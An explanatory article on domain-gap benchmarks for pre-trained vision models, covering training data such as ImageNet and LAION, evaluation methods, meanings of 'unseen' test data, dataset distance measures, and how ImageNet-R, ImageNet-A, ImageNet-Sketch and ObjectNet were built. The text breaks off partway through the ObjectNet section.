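# Domain-gap benchmarks for pre-trained vision models: what ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and VTAB test

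## Pre-trained vision models and how they are tested

A pre-trained vision model is a neural network that has learned from a large, general collection of images before it is given a specific task. It applies a long series of arithmetic operations to turn the pixels of an image into a shorter list of numbers, called features. These features depend on millions or billions of adjustable values, called weights, which are set during pre-training. Someone who wants to sort X-rays or count birds can then start from the pre-trained network, and usually needs far fewer labelled images than they would to train one from scratch.

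Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test images with known answers. A benchmark is a poor measure of how well a model handles new images if the model was trained on the same images or similar ones, and some training sets now hold billions of images. Researchers therefore use domain-gap benchmarks, whose images are meant to differ markedly from the training images, for example by being drawings rather than photographs. ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and VTAB are well-known examples.

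### The training images

ImageNet began as an attempt to illustrate most of the nouns in English. Its builders took categories from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, and used image search engines to find pictures of them in several languages. They paid online workers to confirm that each picture matched its category. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection, known as ImageNet-21k, held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014. ImageNet-1k is the subset used in an annual competition. It has 1,000 non-overlapping categories, 120 of them dog breeds, with 1,281,167 images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. The labels are good, with only five errors in the 1,500 test images that the organisers checked by hand.

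The larger collection is messier. Ridnik, Noy and colleagues (2021) point out in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* that some of its categories contain fewer than ten pictures and that its labels overlap, so that one photograph of a chair is labelled "chair" and another "furniture". They also note that the competition's training images came from the full collection. A network pre-trained on all of ImageNet-21k has therefore normally trained on ImageNet-1k as well, and a test that is new relative to ImageNet-1k may not be new relative to ImageNet-21k.

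Labelling images by hand limits how large a collection can grow. Text from web pages is a rough substitute for hand labels, because many images there come with a line of description. To train CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, Radford, Kim and colleagues gathered 400 million image-text pairs (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They searched for text containing any of 500,000 query terms and took at most 20,000 pairs per term to keep common subjects from dominating the collection. OpenAI never published the collection, so outsiders cannot check whether it contains a given test image.

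LAION, a non-profit research organisation, set out to build an open equivalent. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, extracted every image with alt-text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Alt-text is the wording that a browser shows or reads aloud when it cannot display the picture. They dropped very short texts and very small files, then used OpenAI's own CLIP model to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly, which left about 413 million pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, applied a similar recipe to some 50 billion candidates and kept 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text, without anyone checking the pairs individually.

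The LAION sets consist of links and captions, and users download the pictures themselves. In December 2023 LAION withdrew the larger set after a Stanford researcher found links in it to suspected child sexual abuse material. LAION (2024) replaced it the following August with Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version of about 5.5 billion pairs. Most open replications of CLIP train on LAION data, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), so that data is the natural place to look for leaked test images. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) describes a far larger collection of 100 billion pairs, ten times the largest reported before it.

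### How the networks learn

Supervised training uses the category labels. Given a photograph of a goldfish from ImageNet-1k, the network computes a score for each of the 1,000 classes. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to "goldfish". It is about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01. An optimisation procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other images. Afterwards, researchers usually discard the last layer, which produces the class scores, and keep its input features. The labels influence which differences between images those features preserve. ImageNet-1k has a single label for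 all traffic and street signs, and Radford and colleagues suspect that this is one reason why the features of the best public ImageNet model did 14.7 percentage points worse than CLIP's at telling German traffic signs apart.

CLIP replaces the fixed list of classes with captions. It has one network for images and one for text, and both produce lists of numbers of the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. It trains on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. For every image in the batch, it computes the similarity to every caption (the cosine of the angle between the two lists), which gives 32,768 correct pairings and more than a billion wrong ones. The loss is the same as before, except that the captions in the batch serve as the classes. CLIP applies softmax over all the captions for each image and over all the images for each caption, then averages the two losses.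 Training moves the goldfish photograph's list towards that of its own caption and away from the others. Radford and colleagues first tried training a network to predict the caption word by word, but gave that up because it learned to recognise ImageNet's classes far more slowly.

Self-supervised training uses no labels or captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, which trains a network by comparing crops of the same image. The program takes two large crops of the goldfish photograph, each typically covering more than half of it, and several small ones. A "student" network processes all the crops, while a "teacher" network of the same design processes only the large ones. Training adjusts the student so that its output for one crop matches the teacher's output for a different crop. To match the teacher's output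 for the whole fish when given only the tail, the student has to represent what the two crops have in common. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's. The two networks could match trivially by giving the same output for every image, so DINO makes two adjustments to the teacher's output. It subtracts a running average so that no single output value dominates, and it sharpens the result so that the values do not become uniform.

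Self-supervised models train without labels, but their training data can still include ImageNet's images. The original DINO trained on ImageNet with the labels removed. Its much larger successor, described in *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), trained on 1,689 million images selected for balance from about 17 billion public Instagram images, along with ImageNet-1k and the full ImageNet. One training batch in ten came from ImageNet-1k alone. *Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes a newer model trained on the same data, with the same one-in-ten share.

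### Four ways of testing

Suppose a test set contains an ink drawing of a goldfish, along with drawings from 199 other classes. Four common methods test whether a pre-trained model can classify the goldfish. Zero-shot classification and the linear probe test what the model learned in pre-training, while fine-tuning and class-incremental learning let it learn further.

Zero-shot classification needs a model that processes text as well as images, such as CLIP. The tester writes a sentence for each class, typically "A photo of a goldfish." or similar, and the text network converts each sentence into a list of numbers. The image network does the same for the test image, and the model's answer is the class whose numbers are closest to the image's. The model's weights don't change, and the tester supplies no example images. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet's images correctly this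 way, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. In older research, "zero-shot" meant recognising categories absent from training, but Radford and colleagues use it for datasets the model has not trained on, so CLIP may well have processed thousands of captioned goldfish images during training.

A linear probe uses labelled examples from the test's own classes. The tester runs a set of labelled drawings through the network, stores the features and trains a simple classifier on them. For each class, the classifier multiplies every feature by a separate multiplier and adds up the results, then it picks the class with the highest total. With a mid-sized network that outputs 768 features, 200 classes require about 154,000 multipliers, compared with about 85 million weights in the network itself. Those weights stay frozen, so training the classifier does not change the features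 that the goldfish drawing produces. If those features do not separate goldfish from other fish, a linear classifier can do very little to tell them apart.

Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes to fine-tuning because fine-tuning can cover up for poor pre-training, while a linear classifier on unchanged features exposes it. The probe still learns where to put the boundaries between classes, and this can raise accuracy considerably. With a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%. Caron and colleagues also use a variant with no trained classifier, which gives each test image the label most common among the stored examples whose features are nearest to its own.

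Fine-tuning continues training the pre-trained network on labelled drawings, which changes its weights and therefore its features. After a few passes, its features for an ink drawing of a goldfish may capture outlines where the old ones relied on colour. Fine-tuning usually gives higher accuracy than a linear probe, but a high score can come from good pre-trained features or from effective learning during fine-tuning, and only a comparison with the frozen network can separate the two.

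Class-incremental learning is a form of continual learning, the study of systems that keep learning as new data arrive. The survey *Continual Learning with Pre-Trained Models* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a sequence of stages, each of which introduces new classes and gives the method access only to that stage's data. Say the 200 classes arrive in ten groups of 20, with goldfish in the first. The model must pick the right label for a goldfish drawing from 20 classes after the first stage and from all 200 after the tenth, when it no longer has access to the goldfish training drawings and isn't told which group the drawing belongs to. Networks that only train on each new group tend to lose the ability to recognize earlier classes, a failure known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers usually report accuracy after the last stage and the average over all stages.

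Class-incremental learning allows a method to train the network but does not require it. A method can retrain the whole network at every stage, add small trainable parts to a frozen network, or leave the network unchanged and store only an average of the features for each new class. In the last case, the set-up is close to another test of frozen features.

A low zero-shot score on unfamiliar material shows that a model lacks the knowledge, but not how quickly the model could learn it. CLIP, for example, did poorly at zero-shot detection of tumours in images of lymph nodes. Radford and colleagues doubted whether such a score means much, since almost no human could do the task without instruction either.

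### The call for unfamiliar material

Continual learning methods used to start from a network with random weights, so any accuracy it reached came from what it learned during training. The newer practice is to start from a pre-trained model, which may already know the material. Zhou and colleagues argue that continual learning is meant to let a system acquire knowledge it lacked, yet pre-trained models seldom meet unfamiliar information, and training them again on part of their own pre-training data can be redundant. Most of the methods they survey start from a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, and they call evaluating such a network on ImageNet "meaningless".

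They conclude that the field needs new datasets with a large domain gap to ImageNet. For their own comparison they kept two traditional benchmarks, CIFAR-100 (small images of everyday things) and CUB-200 (bird species), and added five that they describe as having such a gap:

- ImageNet-R, made of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes
- ImageNet-A, photographs selected because a standard ImageNet classifier got them wrong
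- ObjectNet, household objects photographed at odd angles and in odd places
- OmniBenchmark, which spans a very broad range of categories
- VTAB, a suite of tasks from several fields, including medical and satellite images

Zhou and colleagues do not measure the size of the gap but rely on its general acknowledgement in the field. The gap is also relative to ImageNet, which suits the networks they tested but does not establish whether a gap exists for a model trained on LAION's billions of web images, which include many drawings and odd photographs. They expected their list to age as training data grew, and asked for further benchmarks built from data that models "have not previously encountered and must learn". These are separate requirements, because the ink goldfish could be missing from every training set and still require no learning if a model's features already place it among the goldfish.

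## What it means for a model not to have seen something

Researchers who call test material "unseen" may mean that the model was not trained on that particular image, category, appearance or task. A benchmark is often unseen in only one of these senses. For example, an ink drawing of a goldfish may be missing from the training data even though the data includes thousands of goldfish photographs and thousands of other ink drawings.

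### Four senses of "unseen"

Some notation helps distinguish the different senses of "not seen." Let x be an image and y its label. P(x) is the probability of encountering image x, and P(y|x) is the probability of label y given that image. The label set is the list of permitted labels.

An image is new in the narrowest sense if the training set contains neither it nor a near copy. Such an image can still come from the same distribution as the training images. For example, ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs come from the same process as its training photographs and have the same 1,000 labels, but each is new to a network trained only on the training set.

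When the appearance is new, familiar categories look different because the style, viewpoint or background has changed. The distribution of images, P(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an image, P(y|x), does not, since an ink drawing of a goldfish is still labeled "goldfish". Statisticians call this covariate shift ("covariate" is their word for an input), and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines it this way.

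A new category adds a label that was absent from the training labels. ImageNet-1k has a class for goldfish but none for seahorses, so a classifier trained on it has no output for a seahorse. P(x) also changes, because pictures of seahorses arrive with the label, but the defining change is in the label set. Zhou and colleagues draw the same line within continual learning. Class-incremental learning changes both P(x) and the labels at every stage, whereas domain-incremental learning changes only P(x), as when cartoons of some classes are followed by oil paintings of the same classes. Techniques for one do not necessarily suit the other. For example, Marouf, Roy and colleagues (2023) note in *Enhancing Plasticity for First Session Adaptation Continual Learning* that existing methods for adapting a model continually during testing assume a fixed label set.

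The definition needs some adjustment for networks that learn without a fixed list of labels. DINO trains without labels, so a category can be new to it only if that category never appeared in the training images. CLIP trains on images paired with captions, which can name almost anything.

In a new task, the model has to answer a different question about the image, for instance how many goldfish it shows instead of what kind of animal. The rule linking x to y changes, and usually the label set does too, as in this example, where the labels become numbers. If only the rule changes, statisticians call this concept shift, a change in P(y|x). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives an extreme example, a two-way classification in which every answer is reversed in the second dataset. A model that is perfect on the first dataset gets everything wrong on the second, although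 it has seen all the images and both labels.

P(x) can also change a great deal without introducing anything new. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* lists sub-population shift as one type of shift, in which the data are a mixture of groups and only the proportions change. Suppose that 2% of a web collection of two billion images are drawings. A test made up entirely of drawings is a large covariate shift, but a model trained on the collection has had 40 million drawings to learn from. For a network trained only on photographs, the same test contains a kind of image it has never seen.

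### Four hard cases

For a network trained on ImageNet-1k, which consists mostly of photographs, a sketch of a goldfish is a new image with a new appearance, but the category and the task are familiar. A model trained on web data has probably seen sketches too, and may have been trained on this one.

A photograph of a chair lying on its side has a familiar style and category but an unusual viewpoint. More data may help less here than one would expect, because people mostly photograph chairs standing up. A billion of their photographs will include more toppled chairs than a million would, but not a larger proportion.

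Whether a model has seen a category before can depend on whether the category is defined by its name or its appearance. A model may have trained on many pictures labelled "field", all taken from the ground, with a horizon and rows of crops. In a satellite image, the same land is a patchwork of coloured rectangles, so the model has trained on the label but on little that looks like this image.

*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) explains formally why the notation does not settle this case. Covariate shift requires P(y|x) to be the same in training and test. But training data determine P(y|x) only for the kinds of image that the training source can produce, which mathematicians call its support. Outside the support, P(y|x) could take any value without contradicting the training data, so there is nothing definite to compare. If no training image is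 close to the patchwork, the claim that it "still" shows a field depends on human convention. The same is true of the ink goldfish if the training set has no drawings.

The last case is an ordinary photograph that a network misclassifies. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification*, tested a mid-sized network trained only on ImageNet-1k. It correctly labelled 79.2% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and got about 10,400 wrong. The misclassified photographs have a familiar appearance, categories and task, and are new only as individual images. The 39,600 that the network got right are new in the same way, so this kind of newness does not by itself make a picture difficult. A picture may be difficult for reasons unrelated to newness, such as an object that is small, half hidden or similar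 to something in another class.

### How much is left that is new

The claim that pre-trained models seldom meet unfamiliar material, which Zhou and colleagues make in a sentence, depends on at least three premises:

1. Large training sets cover most of the kinds of picture that people put online.
2. Researchers build their tests from pictures of those same kinds.
3. A model has nothing left to learn about material that its training data already covered.

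If all three are true, a good score on such a test reflects pre-training, and the test cannot provide much evidence about learning. How plausible they are depends on which sense of "unseen" is meant.

The claim about web data's coverage is strong for everyday categories, since CLIP's training images came from searches for 500,000 terms, which can have missed few everyday objects. It is weaker for specialist categories, such as types of tissue under a microscope. For appearance, the claim is plausible for drawings, toys and sculptures, which people post in great numbers, but less so for toppled chairs. For individual images, the size of the crawl matters less than whether the picture was online at the time, and a photograph taken specially for a test was not. For tasks, the captions matter as well as the images. A crawl may hold a million pictures of aquariums with captions that almost never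 give the number of fish.

The premise about learning is false as stated. ImageNet-1k has nearly 1,300 training photographs per class, yet the network that Hwang and colleagues tested still misclassified a fifth of the validation set. Material can be old in three of the four senses and still leave a model much to learn. The argument is therefore strongest for common categories in popular styles, when the model was trained on web data and already classifies those categories well. The argument's first step fails for a network trained only on ImageNet-1k, because 1,000 classes of mostly photographs leave out most of what is online.

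Researchers can check part of the argument by comparing lists of class names. In *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization*, Braccaioli, Vettoruzzo and colleagues (2025) did this to find how many classes in Meta-Album, a collection of 30 labelled datasets in ten domains ranging from large animals to microscopy, are already in ImageNet-1k. They first put all names into lower case, removed underscores and apostrophes, and looked for identical ones. That misses synonyms and variant spellings, so they used CLIP to compute how similar each remaining name was to its closest counterpart on the other list. They set the threshold for a match at 0.83, the median of the datasets' 90th-percentile similarity scores.

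By this count, more than half of the classes in the Large Animals datasets overlap with ImageNet-1k, and the overlap is also substantial for human actions and remote sensing (pictures taken from above). The count is rough. A threshold set this way guarantees some matches, whether or not the names mean the same thing, because in about half of the datasets at least a tenth of the scores must reach it. The count can also miss real overlap. The Small Animals datasets use Latin names, which CLIP matched so unreliably that Braccaioli and colleagues left them out of the second step, so an insect that ImageNet lists in English counts as new.

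Braccaioli and colleagues also tested whether overlap in class names helps. They trained one model on ImageNet-1k and another on nine of Meta-Album's ten domains, then had both sort pictures from the tenth into five classes, with five labelled examples of each. The ImageNet model benefited on large animals and human actions. They call this memorisation, but they compared class names, not images, so the result suggests that familiar categories help and doesn't show whether the model had seen the same pictures. The ImageNet model fell behind on remote sensing despite the shared names, evidently because familiar names didn't make up for unfamiliar appearance. In a further test on EuroSat, which has ten classes of satellite image, it scored 56.7%, against 78.4% for a model whose training had included Meta-Album's own remote-sensing images.

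### How researchers measure a gap

The simplest measure is the drop in accuracy between ordinary test images and the new ones. The ImageNet-1k network that scored 79.2% on the validation photographs scored 38.0% on ImageNet-R, 33.0% on ObjectNet and 15.0% on ImageNet-A. It scored 28.0% on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. It still lost 12.8 points on ImageNet-V2, whose photographs were collected to replicate the original validation set as closely as possible.

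Other measures compare the images directly. The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, was devised for judging computer-generated pictures. It runs both sets of images through a network called Inception, normally one trained on ImageNet, and treats each set's features as a bell-shaped cloud with a centre and a spread. With a single feature, the distance is the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If photographs average 2 on that feature with a standard deviation of 1, and drawings average 5 with a standard deviation of 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. For many features the formula is

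FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½)

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the lists of averages, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are tables recording how the features vary together, and tr adds up the entries on a table's diagonal. FID ignores labels entirely, so reversing every answer in a dataset would leave it unchanged.

Optimal transport can take labels into account. It treats one dataset as a set of piles of earth and the other as a set of holes, and finds the cheapest way of filling the holes, where moving earth between two images costs more the less alike they are. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, add a second cost for the difference between the labels. Labels from different datasets may have no words in common, so they represent each label by the collection of images that carry it. The cost of moving image x with label y to image x′ with label y′ is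 then

cost² = d(x, x′)² + W(y, y′)²

where d is the distance between the two images and W is itself a transport distance, between all the images labelled y and all those labelled y′. "Goldfish" in one dataset ends up close to "carp" in another if their pictures are alike. Computing every W exactly is very slow, so they approximate each label's images by a bell-shaped cloud, and W² then follows from the same formula as FID. The approximation can only underestimate the exact distance. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) speeds up the calculation further by reducing each dataset to one-dimensional distributions.

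Chen and Xia use optimal transport to handle images outside the support. They match each test image with nearby training images, then measure how far apart the matched images are and how much their labels disagree. From these measurements they derive an upper bound on a model's test error, equal to its error on the training source plus one term for each kind of shift. The image term is multiplied by how sharply the model's output can change when its input changes. A large gap in P(x) may therefore add little error if the model's output barely changes between ink drawings and photographs.

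Hwang and colleagues tested what transport distance predicts as part of ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), which uses eight variants of ImageNet, including ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2. They fine-tuned a pre-trained network on one variant, recorded how its accuracy on the other seven changed, and repeated this with each variant in turn. On average, the network pre-trained on ImageNet-1k gained 1.3 points, while one of the same design pre-trained on two billion LAION images lost 38.1 points. Much of that loss came from the training settings, since a different optimiser with a much smaller step size reduced it to 4.8 points, but the web-trained networks still did worst.

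They then compared the distance between ImageNet-1k and each fine-tuning set with the network's accuracy on ImageNet-1k after fine-tuning. The correlation was between −0.64 and −0.77 across four kinds of pre-training, so networks tended to lose more of their ImageNet accuracy when the new dataset was more distant. With a linear probe, which leaves the features unchanged, the correlation was weak or absent. The evidence is thin, because they left out the synthetic variants and plotted only five datasets. The distance also had no consistent relation to accuracy on the other variants. It seems to indicate how much fine-tuning on a dataset disrupts what a network can already do, but it is not a general measure of difficulty.

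### Why the measures disagree

Which dataset is most distant for a given ImageNet-1k network depends on how the gap is measured. ImageNet-Sketch is farthest from the other datasets by transport distance between the raw images, because it has no colour. ObjectNet is farthest by transport distance between the network's features, and the network's accuracy is lowest on ImageNet-A.

ImageNet-A's low scores are poor evidence of novelty, because its builders chose photographs that a classifier had got wrong. A benchmark made from the 10,400 validation photographs that the ImageNet-1k network misclassified would give that network a score of zero, although every picture comes from the same source as its training data. P(x) would differ only in the proportions of easy and hard pictures, since the easy ones are missing. Zhou and colleagues nevertheless cite a large domain gap when some methods do badly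 on ImageNet-A. Without a separate measurement of the gap, the low score is both the evidence for it and what it is supposed to explain.

Feature distances avoid this circularity but depend on the network that computes the features. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi criticise an earlier distance because its result depends heavily on the network used as a probe. Their own method needs no network when it compares raw pixels, but it does when researchers apply it to features, as Hwang and colleagues did. The training labels influence what the features preserve, so two sets of images can come out close together because the network does not represent what separates them. FID and CLIP-based checks of class names have the same weakness.

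Hwang and colleagues prefer the feature distances because they agree better with what the datasets' designers intended. Among the realistic datasets, for example, ImageNet-V2 is the closest to ImageNet-1k and ObjectNet is the farthest. That is a good reason only if the designers' intentions are a reliable guide to the gap. Hwang and colleagues also used the same ImageNet-trained network to compute the distances for every model, including the one pre-trained on LAION. The results therefore measure each dataset's distance from ImageNet in that network's features, and do not show how far any of the datasets is from LAION.

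### Five benchmarks and two kinds of training data

Accuracy gives a hint about what web data add. Hwang and colleagues compared a network pre-trained on ImageNet-21k with one pre-trained on two billion LAION images. Both were then trained on ImageNet-1k. The LAION network did 12.0 points better on ImageNet-R and 12.2 points better on ImageNet-Sketch, but only 2.7 points better on ObjectNet and 1.7 points worse on ImageNet-A. This is what one would expect if the web supplies many drawings and relatively few toppled chairs, but the two networks also learned by different methods, so the comparison doesn't prove it. Finding out what a web collection holds requires searching the collection itself, for instance with a classifier that separates photographs from renditions.

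The entries for web data below are therefore judgements based on how each benchmark was built. "ImageNet" means ImageNet-1k. ImageNet-21k training data covers more of the categories, though still mostly in photographs.

| Benchmark | Training data | New images? | New categories? | New appearance? | New task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | ImageNet | Yes | No | Yes: drawings, sculptures, toys | No |
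| ImageNet-R | Web | Doubtful | No | Mostly no | No |
| ImageNet-A | ImageNet | Yes | No | Little: photographs chosen for difficulty | No |
| ImageNet-A | Web | Doubtful | No | Little | No |
| ObjectNet | ImageNet | Yes | Some | Yes: viewpoints and backgrounds | No |
| ObjectNet | Web | Probably | Few if any | Partly: rare viewpoints | No |
| VTAB | ImageNet | Mostly | Many | Partly: medical and satellite images | Partly: counting, judging distance |
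| VTAB | Web | Varies by dataset | Few, mostly specialist | Partly: medical images | Partly |
| OmniBenchmark | ImageNet | Mostly | Many | Little | No |
| OmniBenchmark | Web | Doubtful | Few | Little | No |

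## Known categories in unfamiliar form: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

All the classes in ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, and about a third of those in ObjectNet, are also in ImageNet-1k. A network trained on ImageNet-1k can therefore be tested on these shared classes without further training, which is the benchmarks' intended use. For a test with 200 classes, the tester ignores the network's scores for the other 800 and takes the class with the highest remaining score as the answer. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so the fair comparison is with ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes.

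### ImageNet-R

ImageNet consists mostly of photographs because its annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings". *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a collection of the kinds of images those instructions excluded. Earlier experiments suggested that networks identify objects largely by texture, whereas people recognise a scene in a line drawing as quickly as in a photograph. An embroidered goldfish has the outline of a goldfish but the texture of thread, so a network that relies on scales and sheen should misclassify it.

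The ImageNet-R team searched the web, mainly the photo-sharing site Flickr, for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "plush object". Paid online workers kept the images that showed the right class, such as a lighthouse for the search "lighthouse cartoon". Graduate students then removed images that had a wrong label or showed more than one class. The team also added line drawings from an older collection, ImageNet-Sketch. The finished dataset has 30,000 images in 200 classes and no training set.

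The choice of classes makes the test easier than it might have been. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted mistakes to be glaring, and did not want annotators to have to tell a cartoon Norwich terrier from a cartoon Norfolk terrier. They also favoured classes with plenty of renditions, such as strawberries, which are easier to find in paintings than radiators. The test therefore consists of distinctive things that people like to draw, and a large web crawl is most likely to pick up renditions of those same things.

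Their main network, a standard 50-layer design called ResNet-50, got 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the 200 classes wrong and 63.9% of the renditions. A version with 152 layers got 58.7% of the renditions wrong. Pre-training ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k hardly helped, lowering its error on renditions to 62.8%. A network pre-trained on about a billion Instagram images did better, but Hendrycks and colleagues discounted that result because Instagram has renditions and ImageNet excludes them.

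ImageNet-R was built to compare ways of making networks robust and to test some researchers' claim that techniques developed against artificial distortions, such as added noise, do not help with changes that occur naturally. The results gave evidence against this claim. Two such techniques, DeepAugment and AugMix, together cut the error on renditions from 63.9% to 53.2%, although neither uses any real drawings. DeepAugment runs each training photograph through a network built to compress or enlarge pictures, while randomly disturbing that network's internal workings, and adds the distorted result to the training set. AugMix applies random combinations of simple image operations.

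The gain did not carry over to another dataset the same paper introduced, a set of shop fronts from Google Street View with training pictures from North America and test pictures from France. Error rates roughly doubled on the French pictures, and none of the augmentation techniques helped much. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that researchers must study several kinds of shift at once, since no method they tried improved robustness consistently.

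### ImageNet-Sketch

ImageNet-Sketch is a year older than ImageNet-R and covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, limiting the results to black and white. They took 100 results per class and deleted the irrelevant ones by hand, aiming to keep 50. When fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach 50, so the roughly 50,000 images include some repeats.

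Wang and colleagues used sketches to test whether a network could recognise objects by their overall shape, without colour or texture. AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly. It labelled an Afghan hound a mop and a stethoscope a hook, apparently because of the fur in one sketch and a curve in the other. Wang and colleagues' own training method, which penalises a network when it can predict the class from small patches, raised the score by only about one percentage point.

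*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R. This is right about style, since sketches are one kind of rendition, but ImageNet-Sketch has five times as many classes, including the near-identical dog breeds that ImageNet-R leaves out. Some of these breeds may be impossible for anyone to tell apart in black and white.

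### ImageNet-A

The images in ImageNet-A are ordinary photographs selected for difficulty through adversarial filtering, which takes a large pool of candidates and deletes every item that a chosen model gets right. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) suspected that ImageNet scores overstated what networks could do. Cows tend to stand on green pasture, for example, so a network can often get a cow right by recognising grass. Removing the photographs that a network can classify through such shortcuts should leave those that show what it cannot do.

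ImageNet-A covers 200 ImageNet classes, chosen so that mistakes would be glaring. It leaves out classes that are rare (snow leopard), that had changed since 2012 (iPod), that usually form the background (valley) or that overlap with others (bee and honeycomb). Its photographs come from iNaturalist, a site where people share pictures of wildlife, and from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo.

The team filtered the photographs using two ResNet-50 networks, each of which classified ten different crops of every photograph. They removed a photograph if either network classified even one crop correctly. To exclude near misses, they also removed it if either network gave the correct class a probability above 15%. They allowed each mix-up, such as Persian cat and lynx, at most 15 times so that a few common ones would not dominate. Graduate students who had memorised the class list then chose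 clear photographs showing only one of the classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, for example, and 8,925 remained after filtering with the networks. The limit on repeated mix-ups cut that to 1,452, so the networks must have confused dragonflies with at least 97 other classes. The students picked 80, about one in a thousand of the original photographs, although they could have found hundreds more with more time. The finished ImageNet-A has 7,500 images across all classes.

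A newly trained ResNet-50 that was not used in the filtering scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A. AlexNet scored 1.8% and DenseNet-121 about 2%. Ordinary classifiers usually get at least 90% on normal photographs of these classes. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that their graduate students would also get about 90% of ImageNet-A right, so people who know the class list well can probably recognise most of the photographs. They concluded that networks with different designs have the same weaknesses. For example, networks associated shovels with snow, and variously labelled a swimming alligator a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

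The catch is that the filter defines difficulty by the mistakes of one kind of network. Suppose that two networks each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and that 40 of their mistakes are on the same photographs. If the first network does the filtering, 100 photographs remain. It scores zero on them, while the second gets 60 right. If the second does the filtering, the scores are the other way round. The two are equally good on the whole pool, yet either can be made to look hopeless. In general, a network's accuracy on a filtered set is

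P(new network right | filter network wrong)

which depends both on how good the new network is and on how far its mistakes coincide with those of the filter.

Networks from the same period as ResNet-50 evidently shared most of its mistakes, and later ones shared fewer. Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet, scored 14.6%. A small version of DeiT, a newer design called a vision transformer, scored 19.0% and a larger one scored 28.2%, although both were trained only on ImageNet-1k. The test photographs were just as new to DeiT as to ResNet-50, so the size of the domain gap can't account for the difference between 2% and 28%.

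More training data also helped more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-R. Pre-training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-21k raised its accuracy from 2.2% to 11.4% on ImageNet-A, but by only about one point on ImageNet-R. This would be expected if ImageNet-A is hard because it contains unusual photographs, which a larger collection is more likely to include, and ImageNet-R is hard because it contains styles that ImageNet-21k mostly lacks. Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of the images, about 30 per class, and it still classified less than 2% of the rest correctly.

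The Fréchet inception distance between ImageNet-A and ImageNet's validation photographs is 50.4, compared with about 1 between ImageNet's own validation and test photographs. ImageNet-A clearly differs from ImageNet, but its pictures came partly from other websites and then went through a filter that kept perhaps one in ten. Either step could have shifted the average features substantially. Comparing ImageNet with the unfiltered downloads would separate the two effects.

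### ObjectNet

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A use pictures that people had already put online. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues had new photographs taken, borrowing the idea of a control from experimental science. People who share a photograph of a chair usually show it upright, from the front and in a dining room, and a network can learn to depend on these cues. If the object's orientation, the room and the camera angle are chosen at random, the cues no longer help.

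Barbu and colleagues began with a list of 420 common household objects. They dropped 55, such as beds and fire alarms, because they were hard to move, unsafe, private, alive or confusing, and another 52 because too few people owned them. That left 313, of which 113 are also ImageNet classes.

The photographers were workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who used their own phones in their own homes. A worker chose an object from a list of ten. The description was a few words long and had no picture, because a picture might have steered people towards a particular kind of chair or teapot. The program then assigned:

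- one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom)
- one of three camera angles (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees)
- one of 50 rotations of the object

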